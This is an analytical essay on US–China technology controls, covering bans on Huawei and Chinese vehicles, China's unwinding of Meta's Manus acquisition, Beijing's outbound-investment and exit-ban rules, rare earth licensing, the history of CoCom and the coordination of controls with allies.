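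Huawei's annual reports allow a rough comparison between losing customers and losing inputs. Between 2020 and 2022, several Western countries were restricting Huawei's network equipment, while American export controls were cutting off the advanced chips its phones needed. Annual revenue from its carrier business, which sells network equipment, fell 6%, from 302.6 billion yuan to 284.0 billion. Revenue from phones and other consumer devices fell 56%, from 482.9 billion to 214.5 billion.

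The comparison exaggerates the difference, because some of the fall in consumer revenue came from the sale of the Honor phone business. Export controls also affected network equipment, but Huawei had stockpiled chips for it. China was also building the world's largest 5G network, and carriers in Africa, the Middle East and other regions kept buying from Huawei. The company lost some ground outside China, but the research firm Dell'Oro estimates that it still had around 30% of the world market for telecoms equipment in 2024. The bans shut Huawei out of parts of some rich markets, but it kept the scale it needed to compete.

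Sweden's ban also shows how China can retaliate. After the Swedish telecoms regulator excluded Huawei and ZTE from 5G networks in October 2020, the share of a major Chinese 5G contract held by Sweden's Ericsson, which had opposed the ban, fell from about 11% to 2%. A country whose companies sell a lot in China can therefore lose more exports than it takes from its rival.

### Security or protection?

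The sponsors of the vehicle bill openly cite both data collection and competition. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar calls Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices" and also wants to stop them undercutting American ones. Most of the statements quoted there focus on jobs and competition. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in July that the bill needed substantial changes (Li, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, 2026).

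The Covered List is easier to criticize as protectionist. Making a robot in the United States doesn't by itself make its software secure, and a robot from Japan poses no obvious Chinese threat. The FCC's router listing cites Chinese hacking campaigns, but in one of them, Volt Typhoon, most of the hijacked routers were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Requiring longer security support would have addressed that weakness more directly. Defenders can reply that domestic production has some security value, because a country that can't make its own routers or inverters will struggle to get them in a crisis.

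Protectionism doesn't explain every decision. Refusing Polestar put work at an American factory at risk, which makes more sense if officials were worried about who controlled the company. But officials approved Volvo, which has the same Chinese parent, and that shows how much discretion they have. Without published reasons, outsiders can't easily tell which risks decided the outcomes.

Trade law places few practical limits on these measures. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid countries to treat imports worse than domestic goods, but allow some exceptions for essential security. In 2022 WTO panels rejected the American argument that security justified its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to a body that had no judges, so the rulings never took effect. American courts can be a stronger check. In 2026 the Supreme Court limited the president's power to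 impose certain tariffs, as CEPA notes. The vehicle rule looks safer, because it bans transactions instead of taxing them, and the emergency law behind it expressly allows the president to prohibit imports.

A long ban could also weaken the industry it protects. American carmakers would face less pressure at home to match Chinese brands' prices and technology, but would still have to compete with those brands in Europe and other export markets. Chinese brands' share of new car sales in Europe reached 14.6% in September 2026, up from 10.7% in the second quarter.

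## What changes when the rival has technology of its own to protect?

A country that gets most of its technology from abroad has little reason to stop technology from leaving. Once its own companies have something foreigners want, its government can restrict foreign takeovers and the movement of staff and know-how, as other countries once did to it. Saleem's *China Is Rapidly Deploying Its Own Export Controls* summarises a report by the research institute MERICS that describes China as moving from "technology seeker to a technology provider". The clearest sign so far that Beijing sees AI as technology to protect came in April 2026, when it ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to give up a start-up Meta had already bought.

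### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that independently carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The company launched Manus in March 2025. By early May, the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark had led a $75 million investment in the company, and the US Treasury was asking whether the new American rules on outbound investment covered the deal.

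Benchmark's lawyers had advised that US rules on outbound investment did not cover its investment in Manus, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). They reasoned that Manus built its product on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others instead of training its own. They also thought that Manus was not really based in China, because its parent was a Cayman Islands company with staff in four countries. The argument about models was open to doubt, since Manus fine-tuned some of them and its chief scientist had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities".

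That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. Chinese technology companies sometimes do this to escape conflicting demands from Beijing and Washington, according to the law firm O'Melveny in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta completed its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus on 29 December. It promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, as Chan, Leung and Chan reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

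In January 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry said it would check whether Meta's deal with Manus complied with the laws on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were considering whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore. In March Beijing barred Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to FDD's *China Introduces New Outbound Investment Laws To Prevent U.S. Decoupling* (2026).

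On 27 April China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the acquisition in a single sentence that gave no reasons. It acted under 2021 rules on foreign investment that it had never before used to undo a completed deal. O'Melveny points out that the other available laws were less suitable. Export and data controls gave officials no power to reverse a change of ownership, and a merger review would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation.

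By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, as Stan reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). Manus was independent again by September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). But Meta had already integrated the start-up's operations, and an order to return a company can't undo what the buyer's engineers have learned from it.

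Both governments' claims depended on treating Manus as Chinese. Washington claimed the right to control what American investors do for a Chinese AI company, while Beijing claimed control over the sale of a business that a Chinese team had built in China, even after the business had moved to Singapore. Benchmark's lawyers had told Washington that Manus wasn't based in China, and Meta later insisted that its purchase "complied fully with applicable law". The move to Singapore would matter less in Washington under Treasury's October 2026 proposal, which widens the definition of a Chinese company.

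Beijing gave no reasons, so outsiders can only infer them. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, suggests that officials feared losing agent technology, data and skilled staff to an American competitor, and that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese rules. Zhou expects regulators to look at where a company's technology and people come from rather than where it is registered.

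### The outbound investment rules of June 2026

On 1 June 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a regulation on outbound investment, which took effect a month later. It applies to companies, other organisations and individuals in China who directly or indirectly acquire ownership, control or management rights abroad. Xinhua's *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment* gives the full text in English.

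Article 13 bars investors from exporting goods, technology, services or related data that China prohibits from export, and requires them to get permission for those it restricts. It also bars them from transferring such technology by sending technical staff abroad, giving guidance remotely or training people across borders. The American rules on deemed exports and US persons address the same problem, that people can transfer technology by sharing what they know.

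The regulation keeps China's existing system for approving investments abroad. Since 2014, most have needed only a filing, while those in sensitive countries or industries have needed approval, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. Article 15 adds a national security review, which also covers the later transfer or disposal of foreign assets.

Suppose a Chinese company builds a battery materials plant in Hungary, using a process that China restricts. The company must file the investment with Chinese authorities or get their approval. It also needs their permission to send the process documents, post engineers who would pass on the process, or train Hungarian workers by video. If it later sells the plant to a German buyer, Chinese officials can review the sale.

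An investor who makes a prohibited investment must stop, sell the shares or assets by a deadline and give up any illegal gains. Disobeying also brings a fine of 0.5% to 1% of the investment, which would be $10 million to $20 million on a $2 billion deal, so the forced sale is the much greater threat. Officials can also order a sale when an investor defies a security review, and can ban the offender from investing abroad for up to three years.

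The Jerusalem Post describes the regulation as the first comprehensive legal basis for unwinding completed overseas deals. The order against Meta does not contradict this, because the 2021 rules cover foreign investment in Chinese businesses, while the new ones cover Chinese investors and their overseas assets. The newspaper also reports that the regulation bans transfers of talent in sensitive sectors without approval. The text is narrower, restricting the transfer of controlled technology through staff rather than every job abroad. But engineers take their knowledge with them, so a cautious company may treat the two as the same.

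Other articles let Beijing retaliate by restricting trade, investment and visas if a foreign government discriminates against Chinese investors or a foreign company breaks off normal business with Chinese companies. For example, Beijing could respond to American sanctions on a Chinese technology company by blocking an unrelated American acquisition.

Chinese officials say that ministry-level rules no longer suited a time of rising geopolitical risk, and that investors needed better services and protection abroad. They call the retaliatory powers "necessary and defensive", according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026). China invested 429 billion yuan (about $63 billion) abroad in the first four months of 2026, so it has a lot to protect. The Dutch intervention at Nexperia showed that a Chinese owner can lose control of a foreign company.

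Critics see China's new outbound investment rules as a means of coercion. FDD, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing wants to hinder both American economic pressure and companies trying to move production out of China. *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, from Tracking People's Daily, stresses how much power the rules give the state over every kind of investor.

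The drafting history gives the officials some support. Outbound investment was on the State Council's legislative agenda for 2025, and Meta bought Manus only in the last days of that year, so the deal can't have been the original reason for the regulation. The deal may still have influenced the final text, which restricts the kind of staff transfers that Manus had made. The regulation also doesn't define which deals threaten national security, which leaves officials free to use it against almost any sale they dislike.

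### Limits on travel by technical staff

China has long held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies. In 2026 it began to restrict travel by AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported in May that people doing strategically important AI work needed official approval to travel abroad (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Nobody had published the criteria, and it was unclear whether they depended on seniority or the type of work.

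A formal rule followed on 15 September. It allows exit bans on citizens whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The Japanese news agency Kyodo, in a report carried by the Thai site RYT9, says the rule is aimed at executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. Kyodo adds that nobody yet knows how the authorities will enforce the rule.

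According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, unnamed sources told Bloomberg later that month that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips. Executives are less likely to stay abroad if their families remain at home.

These limits prevent some losses of know-how, but they could also discourage the experts China wants to attract. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home now has to consider whether she could leave again. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious specialists may leave early in their careers, before they become important enough for the government to stop them.

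### Rare earths and batteries

China's 2010 quotas limited the quantity of rare earths it exported. Under the licensing system that began on 4 April 2025, Chinese officials can also decide which foreign customers get them. The system first covered seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and Beijing expanded it on 9 October. Triolo describes China's newer controls as a mirror image of American ones because they restrict how buyers use the goods and apply outside China.

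Triolo blames American chip controls for pushing Beijing to build this system, which it had been preparing since 2022. But China introduced the April licences two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the tariffs were probably the immediate cause.

A first truce, in May 2025, nearly collapsed within weeks when the United States accused China of issuing the licences too slowly. In November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met, China suspended the October expansion and the United States suspended its rule on companies owned by Entity List organisations. By October 2026, Rhodium Group considered the truce shaky.

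China also restricts the know-how needed to replace its products. It bans exports of technology for extracting and separating rare earths, and in December 2023 it extended the ban to technology for making rare earth magnets. In July 2025 it began requiring licences to transfer certain processes for making battery cathodes and refining lithium. A Chinese company can still sell batteries abroad, but it may need permission to teach a foreign partner how to make the materials inside them.

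Restricting goods gives foreign customers a reason to develop substitutes, and restricting know-how makes those substitutes more expensive. The United States combines controls on AI chips with controls on chipmaking tools for the same reason. Bans on sharing know-how work best when nobody else has the knowledge. According to Saleem, MERICS warns that these bans can erode China's advantage where foreign companies already have relevant expertise, because they encourage those companies to develop alternatives. Japanese companies, for example, already make rare earth magnets.

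The table separates China's published rules from reported instructions to companies and staff.

| Measure | Status | What remains unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Order to unwind the Manus deal | Official decision, April 2026 | Beijing's reasons, and its authority over a company that had moved to Singapore |
| Outbound investment regulation | Law since July 2026 | Which deals threaten national security |
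| Exit bans to protect technology | Law since September 2026 | How officials will enforce them |
| Travel approval for AI staff and some relatives | Reported by Bloomberg, no published rule | Who needs approval |
| Bans and licences for rare earth and battery know-how | Law | How readily officials grant licences |
| Rare earth expansion of October 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 | Whether the truce will last |

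### The cost of cutting ties

When technology flows mostly one way, the country that supplies it loses little knowledge by cutting the connection. Suppose a research partnership produces ten useful techniques a year, nine from American engineers and one from Chinese engineers. Ending it would deprive China of nine techniques and the United States of one. If Chinese engineers later contribute five of the ten, each country would lose five. The United States might still want to end the partnership if the five American techniques had military uses, but it could no longer assume that China would lose more.

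Drug discovery and batteries are closer to the second case, and either government can now obstruct exchanges like Ford's licence from CATL or American drug companies' search for new Chinese medicines. Treasury's proposed ban on biotechnology investments would leave most European companies free to invest, but Beijing could deny them access by blocking the export of a listed process or data.

The two governments have also begun to restrict the same investments. Treasury wants to ban American stakes in Chinese AI companies, and Bloomberg reports that Beijing has moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology since the Manus deal. If Beijing no longer wants the money or the advice that comes with it, threatening to withhold them gives Washington little leverage. The ban could still hurt Chinese founders who want American investors.

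Each side's controls can speed up the other's search for substitutes. Beijing has held back purchases of Nvidia's chips to help its own suppliers, and its rare earth licences have led Washington to look for other sources. Triolo expects the American effort to take many years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and dismisses some officials' hope of greatly reducing the country's dependence within a year. Few new suppliers emerged after the 2010 quotas, but governments are now more willing to pay for mines and processing plants that would lose money in an open market.

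Until those plants are running, China has a strong means of retaliation. American missile guidance systems contain rare earth magnets, and Triolo doubts that Beijing will ever license supplies for the American military. He expects the threat of further restrictions to constrain American policy toward China for a decade. The suspension of the ownership rule suggests that this threat may have made Washington more cautious. Even so, the Treasury proposed much broader investment bans in October 2026, and the Commerce Department restricted remote access to AI chips a month later.

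## Can one country make these instruments work alone?

An American ban on investing, teaching or selling services binds Americans, but China can often turn to European, Japanese or Korean investors, universities and suppliers instead. This substitution, called backfilling, weakened the early controls on hardware, when other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by about two-thirds.

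Allies that join a cutoff withhold their own supply and also stop replacing American supply. Suppose a country gets 100 units of some input from abroad: 40 from the United States, 40 from American allies and 20 from elsewhere. Every supplier can raise its sales by a quarter. If the United States alone stops supplying, the others expand from 60 units to 75, and the country loses 25. If the allies stop too, the remaining suppliers expand from 20 units to 25, and the country loses 75, three times as much, although the amount withheld has only doubled.

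### What other countries can replace

Start-ups that lose American investors can easily find capital elsewhere, though the investors' contacts are harder to replace. Under Treasury's October 2026 proposal, for example, European drug companies could still fund Chinese biotech start-ups.

Training is nearly as easy to find elsewhere, at least in subjects that many universities teach. After Washington restricted visas in 2020, CSET pointed out that the United States hosted less than 40% of Chinese students abroad. Pan Jianwei, whom Chinese admirers call the father of China's quantum technology, trained in Europe. Some Canadian policy experts wanted Canada to recruit the researchers the United States was turning away.

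Customers can easily replace American cloud providers with foreign ones only while Washington allows it. The British company Nscale could rent Nvidia chips to ByteDance as easily as an American company could, but it needs more American chips to grow, so Washington can regulate it through a licensing rule.

When a country closes its own market, backfilling means that customers elsewhere buy the goods, as many Europeans now do with Chinese cars. The US government can't stop Germans from buying these cars, so market bans depend heavily on persuading other governments to join.

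### How CoCom worked

CoCom was the longest-running attempt to prevent backfilling. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Their officials met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecoms systems and metalworking machinery. CoCom was never formalized in a treaty because some governments preferred to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. A member could ask for permission to sell a listed item if the item had lost its military importance or the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes.

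In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had agreed on a narrow list. Relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, and exceptions grew to thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too.

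It is hard to tell how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. In 1978, the official who ran the Pentagon's export control work estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Both estimates came from the Pentagon, which wanted strict controls.

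Soviet factories also made poor use of the foreign technology they obtained. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk lower output by trying a new process. At one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Chinese companies face competition and have absorbed foreign technology far better, so a leak could help them much more than it helped Soviet factories.

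### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the gas pipeline

In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, which made them harder for NATO to track. Investigators found that two companies from CoCom countries, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg, had broken the rules by selling the Soviets advanced computer-controlled milling machines, which went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

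Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment, which the French government later described as only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. France's tolerance of a small breach had made a larger one more likely, because Toshiba could reasonably think that refusing would lose it a sale without keeping the technology from the Soviet Union.

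The United States caused a worse quarrel when it enforced its own rules abroad. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies, several of which had contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline that European governments supported. Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and fulfil their contracts, and the sanctions barely affected the Soviet Union.

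These disputes arose in an alliance formed to resist the country it was restricting. The table compares CoCom's conditions with those of today's controls on China.

| Condition | CoCom and the Soviet Union | Today's controls on China |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the technology | Mostly the United States and its allies | Mostly the United States and its allies, for advanced chips |
| Threat to the allies | Direct, with repeated crises | Strong for Japan, distant for the Netherlands and Germany |
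| Trade with the target | At most 10% of members' trade | Largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Power to retaliate | Some, through energy | Great, through minerals and access to a huge market |
| Organisation | Regular meetings and common lists | Separate talks with each government |

Separate talks are slow, which gave Chinese factories time to stockpile lithography machines before Japan and the Netherlands followed the American chip controls.

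Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein have proposed a successor to CoCom that would also cover Russia. They cite how quickly democracies coordinated controls after Russia invaded Ukraine. Common rules would shorten the delays and make enforcement more even. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal body because it would make countries choose openly between the United States and China. They think South Korea might decline to join, and Washington would then have to threaten an ally with sanctions.

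The United States does have one advantage it lacked during the pipeline dispute. Almost every chip factory in the world uses some American tools or design software, so a foreign chip company would find it much harder to defy Washington than the pipeline's suppliers did. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to restrict sales to China only "under significant duress". But because this power comes from tools and software, it gives Washington little influence over a French venture capitalist or an Australian university.

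### Where the allies stand

Allied governments have made the most progress on measures that protect their own companies' technology, such as inbound screening and laws against taking trade secrets abroad. Political support for outbound screening is harder to win because a country's own investors must give up profits mainly to slow a rival.

In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology. The review covers deals made since January 2021, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Member states were to report any risks by 30 June 2026, after which the Commission would consider whether to act. The Council of the EU's *European economic security*, last updated in June 2026, describes the recommendation but no law to screen these investments.

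The EU moves slowly on this partly because its member states hold most of the power over investment policy. Its aim also differs from that of the United States. Sidley's *EU Addresses Technology Leakage Through Outbound Investment Monitoring* (2025) notes that the European review does not single out any country, while the American programme targets Chinese companies. A review of investments in every country outside the EU may be easier for 27 governments to accept, but it collects a lot of information about harmless deals.

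European officials seem more worried about depending on China than about helping it. *EU trade chief will ask CEOs how much decoupling from China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, planned to ask chief executives about a rule that would require three suppliers for critical imports from China. The European Commission also wants to attach conditions to some foreign investments, such as those in electric cars, so that Europe gains technology from them. A December 2025 Commission policy paper lists other countries' export controls on European products among the risks to Europe's defence and space industries, which may mean both Chinese and American controls.

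Boban says Japan was already screening sensitive outbound investments in the second half of the twentieth century. But it avoids naming China in its export controls, and it resisted an American request to extend them to chemicals, which its companies export in large quantities.

By 2025, South Korea had not adopted chip controls to match those of the United States, although its companies cut their sales of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules. The Biden administration gave Samsung and SK Hynix waivers for their Chinese factories, which kept South Korea cooperating but let restricted equipment into China.

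The Netherlands limits exports of ASML's machines but has been reluctant to go further. When Washington criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for older lithography machines, the Dutch government said it would not get involved. Kilcrease (2025) reports in *Choking on Export Controls?* that by July 2025 neither the Netherlands nor Japan had matched the American limits on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories. She still regards the three countries' agreement on equipment as a political success, because they reached it in peacetime and outside any formal body. She credits technical talks, patient diplomacy and goodwill from working together on Russia. Washington would find it hard to rebuild that goodwill while threatening the same allies with tariffs.

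Britain can control exports of know-how better than most countries because its investment law also covers technology licences. But that law would not stop a British fund from investing in a Chinese start-up that needed only money and advice.

### Alignment clauses in trade deals

The second Trump administration has sought help through trade negotiations. In August 2025, the United States and the EU agreed to cooperate on export controls and on reviews of inbound and outbound investment. Their statement gave no details, according to Export Compliance Daily's *USEU Trade Framework Includes Export Control Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025). The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, expects close alignment on investment reviews to be difficult, because individual member states make the decisions in the EU and because American reviews can become political.

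Malaysia and Cambodia accepted much stronger terms that October. If the United States restricts an import for security reasons, it can ask either country to adopt an equivalent measure, according to JD Supra's *Trump Administration strikes trade agreements with four Southeast Asian countries*. Both promised to cooperate on export controls, sanctions and investment screening, and Thailand and Vietnam agreed to work on similar matters. Washington could in principle ask Malaysia to copy its ban on Chinese vehicle software. If Malaysia did, Chinese firms would lose one of the markets that might otherwise replace their American sales.

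The clause caused an argument in Malaysia, which has long tried to stay neutral between the great powers. Yin Shao Loong, of a Malaysian research institute, warned in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* (2025) that the duty to mirror American restrictions would leave the country less free to set its own policy. Malaysia's trade minister defended the agreement as "the best possible outcome", according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. The agreement left a 19% American tariff in place but exempted 1,711 products, including electronics.

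A government that signs an agreement under the threat of tariffs may do as little as it can afterwards. Malaysia also has less to fear now that the US Supreme Court has limited the president's power to impose some tariffs. The US government doesn't seem to rely on promises to cooperate. In November 2026, a year after Malaysia and Thailand made such promises, it required licences for all sales of advanced chips to both countries.

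### Paying companies for lost sales

American companies can also weaken controls by lobbying against them. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) argues that Cold War controls lasted because technology companies depended on the government. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development. Its space and defence agencies were the only customers for semiconductors during the first four years of production.

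By 2024 the federal share of research spending had fallen to 19%, while businesses paid for 75%. Federal purchases account for less than 1% of sales at companies such as Micron and Qualcomm, but companies based in China accounted for almost half of Qualcomm's sales in 2025. Chief executives whose companies depend on Chinese customers have a strong reason to lobby for looser rules, and several went with President Trump to Beijing in May 2026.

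American policy has been unstable as a result. Trump tightened controls on Nvidia's chips early in his second term, then relaxed them after months of pressure from Jensen Huang. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest AI models. Because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, the company in effect had to shut the models down everywhere. The government restored access 18 days later.

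Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. The credits would give companies less reason to fight the controls and would help pay for research that sales to China used to fund. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that losing Chinese customers would not reduce AI chipmakers' output in the short run, because these companies already sell everything they can make. But they expect companies to plan less research if they think their future market will be smaller. They also see some merit in the complaint that the credits would be a handout to some of the world's richest companies, and suggest aiming the credits narrowly at research.

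That would make the credits cheaper but less useful politically. Suppose controls cost a company $4 billion a year in sales, and that it would have made 50 cents of profit on each dollar of those sales and spent 15 cents on research. Replacing the lost profit would cost taxpayers $2 billion a year. A 25% credit on the $600 million of research would cost only $150 million, but the company would still be $1.85 billion worse off and would probably keep lobbying. A tax credit also wouldn't bring back the Chinese programmers who stop using Nvidia's CUDA.

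### Outpacing the rival

Some critics of export controls would rather the United States stay ahead by funding research, subsidising factories and recruiting talented people. These policies don't require an ally's permission, and they give Chinese customers no new reason to abandon American suppliers. But they can take a decade to produce results, and Chinese companies can read the published research and buy many of the resulting products. They are therefore a poor substitute for a control that denies China something it needs this year, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

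The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the main American attempt so far. It provided $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing, plus a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories. By early 2025 TSMC was making advanced chips in Arizona. The act was only partly responsible, because TSMC had announced the factory in 2020, but the subsidies helped pay for it and for the company's later expansion there.

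The act also barred companies that took its subsidies from making significant deals to expand their chip production in China. TSMC and Samsung accepted this condition, so Washington restricted two foreign companies' investments in China without a quarrel with Taiwan or South Korea. This approach works only with companies that want to build in America, and it costs billions of dollars.

The grants proved less durable than the tax credit. Congress raised the credit to 35% in July 2025, but the next month the Trump administration put Intel's unpaid grants toward the price of a government stake of about 10% in the company. This is only one case, but it suggests that Bloomfield and Gordon are right to prefer tax credits, which companies can claim without negotiating with each new administration. However, the CHIPS Act rewards companies for building factories, so it does little for Nvidia, which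 designs its chips and pays others to make them.

Recruitment costs the least of the three instruments, and allies do less harm by competing for the same people, because a Chinese scientist who chooses Toronto over Boston is still not working in a Beijing laboratory. But the Chinese government has tried to benefit from such scientists by encouraging them to serve from "two bases", which means keeping their jobs abroad while reporting on new technology, setting up joint projects and helping to recruit others. CSET therefore wants allies to share intelligence about these programmes and fund joint research, so that universities can replace any Chinese money or students they turn down.
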